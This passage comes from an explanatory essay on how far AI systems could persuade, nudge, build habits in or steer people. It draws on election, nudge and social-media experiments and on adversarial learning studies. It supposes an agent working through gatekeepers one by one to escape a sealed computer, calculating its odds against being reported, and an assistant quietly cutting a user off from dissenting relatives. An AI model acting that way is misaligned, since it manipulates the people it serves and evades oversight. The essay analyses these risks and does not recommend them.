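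Another reply is that a chatbot can adapt to each listener, whereas old campaigns could not. This somewhat weakens the evidence from advertising, since everyone who saw a given advertisement saw the same one. It weakens the evidence from canvassing less, because canvassers hear what voters say and answer it, and the average effect was still zero. Simon adds that in a study of more than 42,000 people, tailoring a chatbot's answers to their attitudes and demographics had little effect, while including more facts had a larger one.

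Software may gain more from trial and error than from tailoring. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that people have trouble predicting which political advertisements will persuade, and that campaigns do better when they test their advertisements. A campaign can run only a limited number of tests. A program with millions of users could run them constantly and also test timing, tone and order, which canvassers do not track. No one knows whether this would turn a few votes per hundred conversations into a much larger effect, because the experiments on older campaigns do not cover it.

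Coppock and colleagues also point out that they measured the effect of one more advertisement, in a year when campaigns aired hundreds of thousands. If each had a small effect that lasted, the total could be large. An agent in daily contact with someone is more like the whole campaign than a single advertisement, which is the main reason to be careful about applying these results to it.

### Competing influences

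Anyone who tries to influence a person competes with other influences on her. The user of the subscription assistant may have a sister who thinks she is wasting her money, a bank that lists her monthly payments, and a budgeting program that reminds her of her decision to cancel. A rival company may offer her the same service for less. If AI makes persuasion easier, it does so for all of these parties, so an improvement in one side's methods need not give it a lasting advantage. Sceptics can add that a superhuman persuader would probably face other superhuman persuaders.

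Election experiments hold everything else constant and add one message, so the small effects they find are the effects of that message alone, not the net result of two campaigns cancelling each other out. Being surrounded by other messages did not seem to weaken the effect further. People in battleground states see many more political advertisements than other Americans, yet Coppock and colleagues found that an extra one worked about equally well on both groups. Competition seems to protect people by offsetting one message with another, without making them harder to persuade.

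That kind of protection depends on someone wanting to oppose the influence. Elections are unusual in having two well-funded opponents who want opposite things and watch each other closely. Hardly anyone earns a living by getting people to cancel subscriptions they don't need. A rival company wants the user's money too, and may use the same tricks. Several AI systems could likewise compete fiercely to be the one a person talks to, while all pushing her to talk for longer.

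Competitors also have to know about an influence to counter it. Rival campaigns can see each other's television advertisements, but the sister cannot see what the assistant tells the user in the evenings unless the user shows her. A program could gradually become the one its user asks about everything, including whether her sister is right, though it cannot isolate her as Jim Jones isolated his followers. The argument from competition is strong for public questions, where opponents are alert and messages are visible, weaker for private decisions, and weakest for people who have few others around them.

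### When one person is enough

A small average effect is less comforting when an agent needs to persuade only one person. A campaign needs many votes, but an AI trying to leave a sealed computer, as in Yudkowsky's game, would have to persuade only one gatekeeper.

Suppose that any one of 1,000 employees could do what the agent wants, and that each has a 0.3 per cent chance of giving in. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent. The agent therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one employee, even though nearly all of them would refuse.

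This assumes that failures have no consequences for the agent. If one refusal in a hundred led to a report, and a report ended the whole attempt, the agent would have a 0.3 per cent chance of success and roughly a 1 per cent chance of being stopped on each approach. Its overall chance of success would fall to about 23 per cent. If one refusal in ten led to a report, it would be about 3 per cent.

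The reply succeeds when an agent can choose among many people and try them quietly. It does little to show that an agent could win over a particular person, whose chance of giving in is still 0.3 per cent however many others there are. It also assumes that a few people in a thousand would take the drastic step in question, and experiments on voting and shopping cannot establish that.

### Nudges and the missing studies

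Unlike the messages discussed so far, nudges do not have to ask people to change their minds, so they are a better test of influence that works around a person's reasoning. Published research once suggested that they work rather well. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 440 results from over 200 publications, covering about 2.1 million people, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, corrected from an initial 0.45. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who received the nudge would score higher than one who did not about 62 times in 100.

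However, combining published studies gives a true average only if the unpublished ones had similar results, and they often don't. Striking results are more likely to be published than disappointing ones, a tendency called publication bias. Suppose a reminder letter really raises sign-ups by one percentage point, and five teams each test it on a few hundred people. Because the groups are small, their results vary by chance: +9, +3, +1, −2 and −6 points. The average is 1, which is correct. But if only the first team publishes, readers will think the letter is nine times as effective as it is.

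This problem is smaller in large trials. With 10,000 people in each group, nearly every team would find an effect between about 0 and 2 points, so it would not matter much which of them published. Statisticians can therefore look for bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than large ones.

Mertens and colleagues checked for publication bias and found signs of it, which they judged moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged it severe. When they averaged over several statistical models of how results might have gone missing, the estimated effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, reached a similar conclusion by another method.

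These corrections have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains that the models assume the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. If the curve's centre is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, and since about 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive, hardly any studies of those nudges can have been published. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones. The data cannot show which is right. Maier and colleagues themselves accept that some nudges might be effective.

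Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging such different studies. The largest effect in the collection comes from a study in which a cafeteria sometimes served 50% larger portions of pasta, and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran that study, said it had nothing to do with nudging. Another study tested text messages reminding teenagers to go to bed. The messages had no effect on the whole group, but the collection included only the result for the 20 white students, who did sleep longer.

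Better evidence comes from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which drew on the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that use behavioural science to improve government services. The paper analysed 126 randomized trials, most of them previously unpublished, covering 23 million people. A typical trial sent people a simpler letter or a reminder and measured the share who took the requested action. The average nudge raised that share by 1.4 percentage points in the nudge units' trials, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

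A typical nudge in the academic studies reached 484 people, while one in the government trials reached about 10,000. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap between the two sets of results to selective publication, made worse by the academic studies' small samples. Most of the rest comes from the nudges themselves, since academics more often met people in person or rearranged their options. When the researchers asked people to guess the government figure beforehand, the median guess was 4 points. This fits the sceptics' claim that people overestimate how easy others are to influence.

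The reply about susceptible people applies to nudges too. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities* (2021) reports that nudges have more effect on people with lower incomes, less financial knowledge and less skill with numbers. Helpful nudges therefore narrowed the gap between them and everyone else, and nudges towards worse options widened it. An agent that used pre-ticked boxes to exploit people would be most successful with poorer people, who are least able to bear a loss.

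Nudges seem to depend on what people already want. *The role of attention and health goals in nudging healthy food choice* describes an experiment in which a nudge towards healthy food worked only on people who had healthy eating as a goal. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review, cites similar evidence that a nudge works better when it favours an option the person already wanted. Nudges may therefore be a poor way to turn people against their own judgement.

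### Why defaults work better than information

DellaVigna and Linos left out changes to defaults, meaning what happens if a person does nothing. Only one of the government trials had tested such a change. The omission matters because defaults are among the most effective nudges. Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of defaults at 0.62 standard deviations before any correction for bias. When Maier and colleagues applied their correction, the effect of giving people information fell to zero, and the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change how options are arranged, which include defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which sorts nudges by the mental process they work on, reports an average effect of 0.58 for defaults and 0.27 for highlighting information, though from few studies.

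Before the information in a letter can change anything, a person must notice the letter, read it, believe it and act on it. If half the people drop out at each step, about 6 in 100 act. With a default, everyone who drops out counts as a yes. The scarcity of attention that Simon describes, a major obstacle to arguments, is therefore part of why defaults work.

The effects can be very large. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries that found organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registers people unless they object. This shows that a default can matter a great deal when most people never get round to making a decision. It does not show that the law overrode anyone's considered judgement, because many of those people had probably never thought about donation.

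The sceptical case is weakest on defaults. The vigilance Mercier describes guards against false claims, and a pre-ticked box contains none. A user who feels strongly can untick it in a second, so a default by itself seldom does more than tilt a single response. But if a user has resolved to cancel a subscription and keeps putting it off, the default renews it each month without anyone having to persuade her.

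## The case that habit and dependence matter more than argument

Defaults can keep a person doing something without persuading her of anything, and some psychologists and economists think habit and dependence do this more powerfully. Much of what people do each day repeats what they did the day before, and they make many decisions by asking whoever they usually ask. A system that shaped a person's routines, or became the one she usually asked, could influence what she does without having to persuade her.

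People do many things they would rather not do. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, cite figures showing that about 70 per cent of smokers say they want to quit, while fewer than one in ten succeed each year. Smokers who want to quit but keep smoking are under the third degree of influence, doing what they would reject on reflection, and cigarettes have this effect without any intelligence. But nicotine acts directly on the brain, whereas software has to work through what people see and do.

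### How a habit forms

Suppose a man opens a video app on the bus home. The bus is the setting, opening the app is the response, and a funny video is the reward. At first he opens the app because he expects to enjoy it. Whenever a video is better than he expected, his brain strengthens the link between sitting on the bus and reaching for his phone. After many repetitions the videos no longer surprise him, but by then being on the bus is enough to make him reach for his phone. *Gamification of Behavior Change* describes a second process that also operates, in which repetition alone strengthens a habit.

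Researchers use the devaluation test to find out whether an action is a habit. They make its reward less attractive and see whether the action continues. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The researchers gave them 45 minutes' access to that drink before one test and a different flavour before another, then counted lever presses while the lever delivered nothing. A mouse that presses to get the drink should press less after just having plenty of it, while a mouse that presses out of habit keeps pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less.

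In 2011, the psychologist David Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or stale popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of it stale as fresh. They ate less of the stale popcorn when they watched in a meeting room or had to use the hand they didn't usually eat with. The habit depended on the usual setting and movement.

Researchers have found it much harder to create habits in people in the laboratory. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed with a different test, in which responding prevents the reward. Some apparent successes may also be mistaken. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn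 that if a researcher doesn't make the reward unattractive enough, deliberate actions will look like habits. These failures suggest that a habit can't be created in a few hours. They don't show that people lack habits, because laboratory training is brief compared with years of a routine such as going to the cinema.

### Why unpredictable rewards keep people going

If a woman finds something interesting every time she checks her phone, she will notice as soon as the interesting things stop. If only one check in ten, at random, turns up something good, she will get ten empty checks in a row about 35 per cent of the time and twenty in a row about 12 per cent of the time. She can infer little from a long run of empty checks, so she has reason to keep looking. Animals that were rewarded only occasionally also keep responding for longer after the rewards end than animals rewarded every time.

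How often a person checks for messages also has little effect on when they arrive, so checking twice as often brings hardly any more of them. Rats form stronger habits when rewards become available with the passage of time than when every lever press has the same chance of producing one. One explanation is that rats on the timed schedule rarely get more rewards by pressing more, so they do not learn to connect the two.

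Persistence is not always habit. A woman who checks her phone because a good message might have come is acting to get a result. The same may be true of many addicts. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* reviews 11 devaluation tests on drug users and reports that eight are evidence against the theory that addiction is a habit. In several tests, young smokers chose between tobacco and chocolate after the researchers had made tobacco less attractive, and more dependent smokers adjusted their choices as readily as less dependent ones. On this view, addicts take drugs because they want them very much when they feel bad. An agent trying to keep someone using a product would then do better to track her moods than her surroundings.

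### How long habits take

Anastasia Buyalskaya, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2023) measured how long habits take to form in ordinary life. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, they used data on more than 30,000 gym members over four years and more than 3,000 hospital workers whose badges recorded whether they washed their hands. For each person, a machine-learning program looked for circumstances that predicted the behaviour, such as the day of the week or the time since the last gym visit. The researchers treated a habit as formed once the person's behaviour was about as predictable as it would get. On average this took about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing.

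Predictability is an imperfect sign of habit, since someone who makes a new decision to exercise every Monday is predictable too. But a second result gives the study some support. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What machine learning reveals about forming a healthy habit*, members with an established gym habit responded much less to a programme of reminders and rewards. If this holds for other habits, whoever establishes one first has an advantage over anyone who later tries to change it, including people who mean well.

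Katy Milkman, another of the researchers, says that how fast a habit forms depends on how complex the behaviour is, how often people repeat it and what reward they get. Three gym visits a week for six months come to 78 repetitions. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) cites figures that Americans check their phones 50 to 80 times a day, so a phone user may reach 78 repetitions in a day or two. Phone habits might therefore form quickly, though Buyalskaya and colleagues did not study them. *Time to Form a Habit*, a review of research on health habits, reports that habits people chose for themselves became stronger. An agent would probably succeed most with habits its user was glad to start.

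### Impulse against considered preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company could make its users worse off while honestly trying to please them. The company takes what people do as a measure of what they want. The paper gives the example of a host who sees a guest eat nearly all the crisps at a party. He concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, when she was hoping he would take it away.

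In their model, a person watches videos one after another. While her interest lasts, each video is worth v to her on reflection, and W is what she could have gained by spending the time on something else. After each video there is a probability q that she is still interested. Once her interest runs out, further videos are worth nothing to her and she would like to leave. But each video also has a probability p of setting off an impulse to watch the next one, and she can leave only after a video that does not. On average:

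Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the videos she wanted to watch and the second covers the ones she watched on impulse. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. She then wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to resist.

| Probability of an impulse (p) | Videos watched | Net value to her |
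|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

A program that maximises viewing will choose videos with a p of about 0.83, which leaves the viewer no better off than if she had never visited. If it goes slightly further, she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts.

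Now suppose the company finds better videos, which hold her interest for 14 on average and set off no impulses. She again watches 14 videos, but she gains 7 instead of 1. The viewing figures are the same in both cases, so a company that relies on them alone may not know which kind of improvement it has made.

The model doesn't show how strong such impulses are in real life. It also limits the harm by assuming that the user correctly foresees how a visit will affect her and stays away when it would leave her worse off. And it leaves out habit, since in the model watching today does not make her want to watch more tomorrow.

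### An experiment on social media use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both self-control and habit. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they let another random group set daily time limits for themselves. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override them immediately.

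The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After they ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that habit played a part, because otherwise use should have returned to normal when the payments ended.

Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted them and kept using the limits into the final weeks. Their group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, which they would have had no reason to do if they always did what they had planned.

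Allcott and colleagues estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of participants' use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because in their model using the apps too much today also makes them more tempting tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. This guidance probably made the limits more effective. When the researchers adjusted their sample to resemble American adults more closely, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased.

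Participants varied widely around this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

This is good evidence that many people spend time on these apps that they would not have chosen in advance, which is a mild form of the third degree of influence. It is weaker evidence that the software is responsible, because the researchers did not vary the design of the apps and participants reported similar trouble with unhealthy food and exercise. The experiment also doesn't suggest that people had lost the ability to resist, since on average they gave up 56 minutes a day for about $2.33. Cutting down had modest benefits. The paid group's overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because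 people could concentrate better, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

### Arranging a person's day

Software can also change the settings that trigger a habit. A program can supply its own trigger by sending a notification at any time, whereas a bus ride comes only twice a day. More than 70 per cent of the participants in the experiment often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. It is unclear how much of this is due to notifications, because the experiment did not vary them. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the effect of autoplay depends on the videos, much as automatic refills matter more for crisps than for salad.

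Changing a routine can also alter important conduct. Henry Brady and John McNulty found that fewer people voted when Los Angeles County merged polling places for an election in 2003, even after counting those who switched to voting by post. Nobody had given these voters an argument for staying at home. Some may have lost a familiar prompt to vote, but for others the new polling place may have been too far away or hard to find.

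An assistant that keeps someone's calendar could make many such changes. Suppose the user of the subscription assistant talks every Sunday evening to the sister who disapproves of the subscription. The assistant could keep suggesting pleasant plans for that time. After a few months the calls might stop, and the user would lose the main source of advice against renewing, even though the assistant never criticized the sister.

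### Handing over decisions

A person can also get into the habit of asking an AI assistant what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company was studying its own product.

To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. These measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, to replace her value judgements with the assistant's, and to lead her to delegate to it actions that ought to reflect her values. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were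 within one level of the human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Anthropic reports in its own summary that severe ratings occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild ratings were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 on each scale. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on one of the scales, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

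Over 50 or more exchanges, some users had the assistant write their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. They apparently sent the messages almost unchanged. Some of the most dependent users asked whether to shower or eat first. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence.

Fewer conversations contained evidence that the potential had become real. The user appeared to have adopted a false belief in about 5 in 10,000 conversations, and to have acted against her own values in about 2 in 10,000. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message may not come back to tell the assistant. The rates are also per conversation, not per person. Someone who talks to an assistant ten times a week has about 500 conversations a year, so the share of users affected at some point could be much higher, unless the same few people account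 for most cases.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users had apparently acted on the assistant's judgement or sent its words as their own, and some of these users wrote things such as "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage disempowering answers. The researchers tested one program that Anthropic had trained to score answers by human preference, and found that choosing answers by its scores did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

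Anthropic stresses that these users were not passively manipulated, since they asked for decisions and usually accepted them with little resistance. This supports the view that dependence can grow without anyone encouraging it. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about what an agent with a goal could do. A system that earned more when people depended on it would have a reason to encourage their questions and answer in ways that brought them back.

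### When reliance is a reasonable choice

Relying on something is often sensible. Patients defer to doctors, and drivers with satellite navigation forget how to read maps. Sharma and colleagues accept that neither deference nor the loss of a skill is disempowering in itself. They ask instead whether a person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not fit her values. Allcott and colleagues also note that a habit can benefit the person who has it. If the user of the subscription assistant has thought it over and wants it to run her week, stopping it would override her will.

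Regret can help distinguish such reliance from subversion. The users who wrote that a message "wasn't me" were disowning what they had done. But people also regret free choices that turn out badly, and those who do not know they have been misled feel no regret.

Another test is whether people would pay for limits or choose them in advance. Allcott and colleagues use this test to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would want to keep an engaging feature and remove an addictive one. The distinction already matters in court. Allcott and colleagues report that jurors in Los Angeles decided in March 2026 that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. However, the test works only for people who recognise their problem. Participants in the experiment tended to underestimate how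 much they would use the apps, though only by about 4 per cent.

A third test is whether the person can stop. Researchers can pay her to give something up for a few weeks, as Allcott and colleagues did, and see whether she manages it and what she does afterwards. They can also add a short delay, as when some participants who reached their time limit had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend it. Someone who still wants to continue after 20 minutes is probably not acting on a passing impulse. But a person may also find it hard to give something up because it is useful, as satellite navigation is in an unfamiliar city.

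The three tests are more informative together. A user who gives up her assistant for a month without much trouble, then decides to go back, is probably relying on it freely. A user who pays for a limit, keeps getting round it and wishes she hadn't is probably not relying on it freely. But a user who believes something false because of the assistant may have no regrets, want no limits and be able to stop, so she would pass all three tests.

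## Whether a learning system can exploit patterns in human choice

Researchers have built programs solely to steer people's choices and measured how well they worked, though only in simple games. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested such programs in three games. The programs had to learn what would influence people from records of how people had played, without being given any psychological principles.

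### Training against a model of a person

A program that learns by trial and error may need hundreds of thousands of attempts, and people are too slow for that. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore trained their programs against an imitation of a person and used real people only at the end.

To make the imitation, they took records of people playing a game under ordinary conditions and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. Such a network carries a memory of earlier choices and rewards from one turn to the next. Before each choice in the records, it assigns a probability to every action the person could take. Training adjusts the network's settings, Θ, to make this total as small as possible:

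L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log π(aₙₜ)

Here, aₙₜ is what person n did on turn t, and π(aₙₜ) is the probability the network assigned to that action. The sums run over all people and all turns. If the network assigned a probability of 0.8 to what the person did, that turn adds 0.22 to the total, and if it assigned 0.1, the turn adds 2.3. The network learns to predict people's actions without any account of why they take them.

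The researchers then froze the imitation and trained a second program, the adversary, to control it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn it the most points. In the first game, the adversary decided which choices to reward, and earned a point whenever the imitation chose one particular option, the target. It learned to maximise

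J = E[g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀]

where g is 1 on a turn when the imitation chooses the target and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over many games. The rules limited how many rewards it could give. An early reward also affects later choices, so the adversary had to plan over the whole game, like the patient agent that sends its user a warm message today for the sake of sales next month.

When real people played, they made the choices instead of the imitation. The imitation updated its memory with each choice, and the adversary used that memory to decide what to do next.

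### Hiding rewards where nobody looks

In the first game, a player chooses 100 times between two squares. After each choice she sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before every choice, the adversary sets whether each square holds a reward. Over the whole game it must place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither is better overall.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their imitation model to the choices of 484 people, then tested the adversary on 157 others. On average, these players chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from equal rewards.

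The adversary did this by placing the target's rewards where the player was likely to find them and the other square's rewards where she was unlikely to. In the following invented example of eight turns, the left square is the target.

| Turn | Left square | Right square | Player picks | Player sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reward | nothing | left | smile |
| 2 | reward | nothing | left | smile |
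| 3 | reward | reward | left | smile |
| 4 | nothing | reward | left | sad face |
| 5 | nothing | nothing | right | sad face |
| 6 | reward | reward | left | smile |
| 7 | nothing | reward | left | sad face |
| 8 | nothing | nothing | right | sad face |

Each square held four rewards, but the player won on four of her six tries on the left and neither of her two on the right, so she concluded that the left was better. The adversary has to place the rewards before she chooses. If it had wrongly expected her to stay on the left on turn 5, she might have found a reward on the right and changed her mind.

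The adversary used other tactics in simulated games against the imitation. After an opening run of rewards, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the imitation choosing the target and saved rewards for later. When the imitation turned to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In one game, the imitation tended to return to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary therefore put a reward on the other square on the next turn, when the imitation was likely to miss it.

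The player never learns what reward the other square would have given, and judging by what she has seen, the target really is better, so her reasoning is not obviously at fault. The adversary misleads her by controlling her evidence, much as the AI adviser did by arranging which reports the politician saw. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a system can use rewards to give people false beliefs than that it can make them act against what they believe.

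The tactics also depended on whom the adversary had trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against artificial players that followed Q-learning, a standard formula that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. This adversary got the artificial players to choose the target about 73 per cent of the time, but only 58.1 per cent against the imitation of people. The adversary trained on human choices reached 76.4 per cent against that imitation and only 55.2 per cent against the artificial players. These results, all from simulations, suggest that the adversary had learned something particular to people, and that an adversary with the wrong model of the player loses most of its effect.

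### Mistakes and misplaced trust

The second game tests attention. On each of 350 turns, the player sees a shape. She must press the space bar for a common one, such as an orange circle, and hold back for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appears on 35 turns. The adversary can choose only which turns those are, and it aims to cause as many mistakes as possible.

The 139 people who played against the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when players were more likely to make mistakes. It didn't put them all there, probably because a cluster would have kept players alert. It also worked without any information about how each person was playing.

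Dezfouli and colleagues call the increase significant for such a simple task, but it amounts to about two extra mistakes in 350 turns, and a lapse of attention is not really a choice. They excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so they could have missed a few players whom the adversary affected badly. Still, the result shows that timing alone can have some effect, which is relevant to any program that decides when to interrupt people.

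The third game is about trust, and it has ten rounds. In each round the player receives 20 units of money and sends as much as she likes to a partner. The experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the partner returns any share of it. The adversary played the partner. One version learned to maximise its own earnings:

Sum over ten rounds of (3 × amount sent − amount returned)

The adversary could earn much only if the player kept sending money, and people generally sent more after a generous repayment. When 209 people played against it, the adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a player sent very little early on, the adversary returned as much as 75 per cent of the tripled amount, which encouraged her to send more. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

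Swindlers do much the same when they pay early investors well, and the adversary learned the method from data alone. But it lost nothing by cheating in the last round, because the game ended there. The same is true of a fraudster who plans to disappear, but not of a company that wants to keep its customers.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second version to make the earnings equal. It received no points until the end, when its score was

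−|partner's total earnings − player's total earnings|

If the player sends 10 of her 20 units, they become 30. If the partner then returns a third of that, both end the round with 20. If she sends fewer than 5, no repayment can make their earnings equal, so the version designed to equalize earnings also began with generous repayments to get her to send more. In games with 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than either the random partner or the selfish version. Both adversaries built trust in the same way, but how they used it depended on the score their designers had chosen.

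### Learned tactics and good guesses

It is hard to judge the adversary's 70 per cent without knowing what a simpler method could do. The contest that the two-option game came from provides a comparison. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to design the game's reward schedule, the rule that decides when a player's choices earn a reward. The contest was meant to test whether using mathematical models of choice, an approach the paper called "choice engineering", would steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Contestants could submit a fixed schedule, the same for every player, or a program that adapted to each player's choices.

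There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, far too many to try on people, but a computer can search for good ones if it has a model of how people choose. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated this with artificial Q-learning players. A simple schedule that put all the target's rewards first and the other option's last got these players to choose the target 55 per cent of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for them raised this to 64 per cent, and an adaptive one to 70 per cent. With schedules optimised for a different model of choice, the figures were only 53 and 52 per cent. Dezfouli and colleagues later found a similar loss.

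In the contest itself, people made the choices. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, a press release about the study, the winning schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as repeating the last choice, following recent trends and exploring. The release reports that the CATIE schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone, in tests on more than 3,000 people.

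However, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that the strongest entry came from a psychological hunch. It was an adaptive program that got 262 people to choose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The two papers' findings probably differ because the first paper is about fixed schedules.

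*Behind RaCaS*, a blog post by members of the team, traces the idea to colleagues who tried early schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stick with an option that seems to have one. Their program rewarded every second click on the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she had committed to the target again. The program placed the other option's rewards on turns when the target also carried a reward, or saved them for the end of the game.

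Players lost a little by following the pattern. They won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could expect from clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options won 28. Little was at stake, since the difference was worth three cents.

Engineering had only a small advantage over intuition among fixed schedules too. The same team's best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, reached roughly 64 per cent and was not significantly different from the winner. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the best fixed schedule reached around 65 per cent, about five points below their adaptive program.

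In this game, a rule that two researchers wrote from a hunch did about as well as an adversary that had learned its tactics from data. These very different methods both reached about 70 per cent, which might mean that little improvement is possible. That would fit the idea that influencing people is more like noughts and crosses than chess. But the evidence for a limit is weak, because Shani-Narkiss and colleagues chose many of their program's settings arbitrarily and expect better ones to increase its effect, and the adversary's training relied on a very small network, with no more than ten units. The learning system's main advantage is that it needs no hunch, so its owner could apply it to thousands of different choices without anyone having to understand them.

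### Who resists

Players differed widely around these averages. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, analysed how such adversaries affect people in the two-option game and the attention game. They fitted networks with only four units, small enough to chart how each outcome changes a player's preference. Such a chart can have resting points, towards which a preference drifts if the same outcome keeps recurring.

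One of these resting points is for a player who keeps choosing the same option and winning nothing. It was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and +1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are log odds, as their units suggest, the player would end up choosing that option about 44 per cent of the time in the first case and 75 per cent in the second. George and colleagues conclude that an adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's responses instead of pushing her from one choice to the next.

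A less dramatic explanation is that the player has learned from experience that the target brings rewards in the long run, which gives her good reason to keep choosing it through a losing streak. She may be learning in the same way as before, but from evidence the adversary has slanted.

George and colleagues also found that a player's resting point under ordinary rewards predicted how susceptible the player was. The correlation was −0.60, so the resting point accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation between players. Coincidentally, 36 per cent of players resisted the adversary, and these players had been nearly indifferent between the options to begin with. If the prediction holds up, a system could identify the people it was most likely to influence before trying to influence them, much as canvassers have used small experiments to find persuadable voters. An auditor could use the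 same measurements to look for signs that a company was steering its users.

Some of the correlation may result from how susceptibility is measured, though. If susceptibility means how far a player moved from her starting point, players who happened to start low would tend to rise more, even if their starting points reflected no lasting trait. A stronger test would measure people on one day, predict who will yield, and introduce the adversary on another day.

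### What the method would need outside the laboratory

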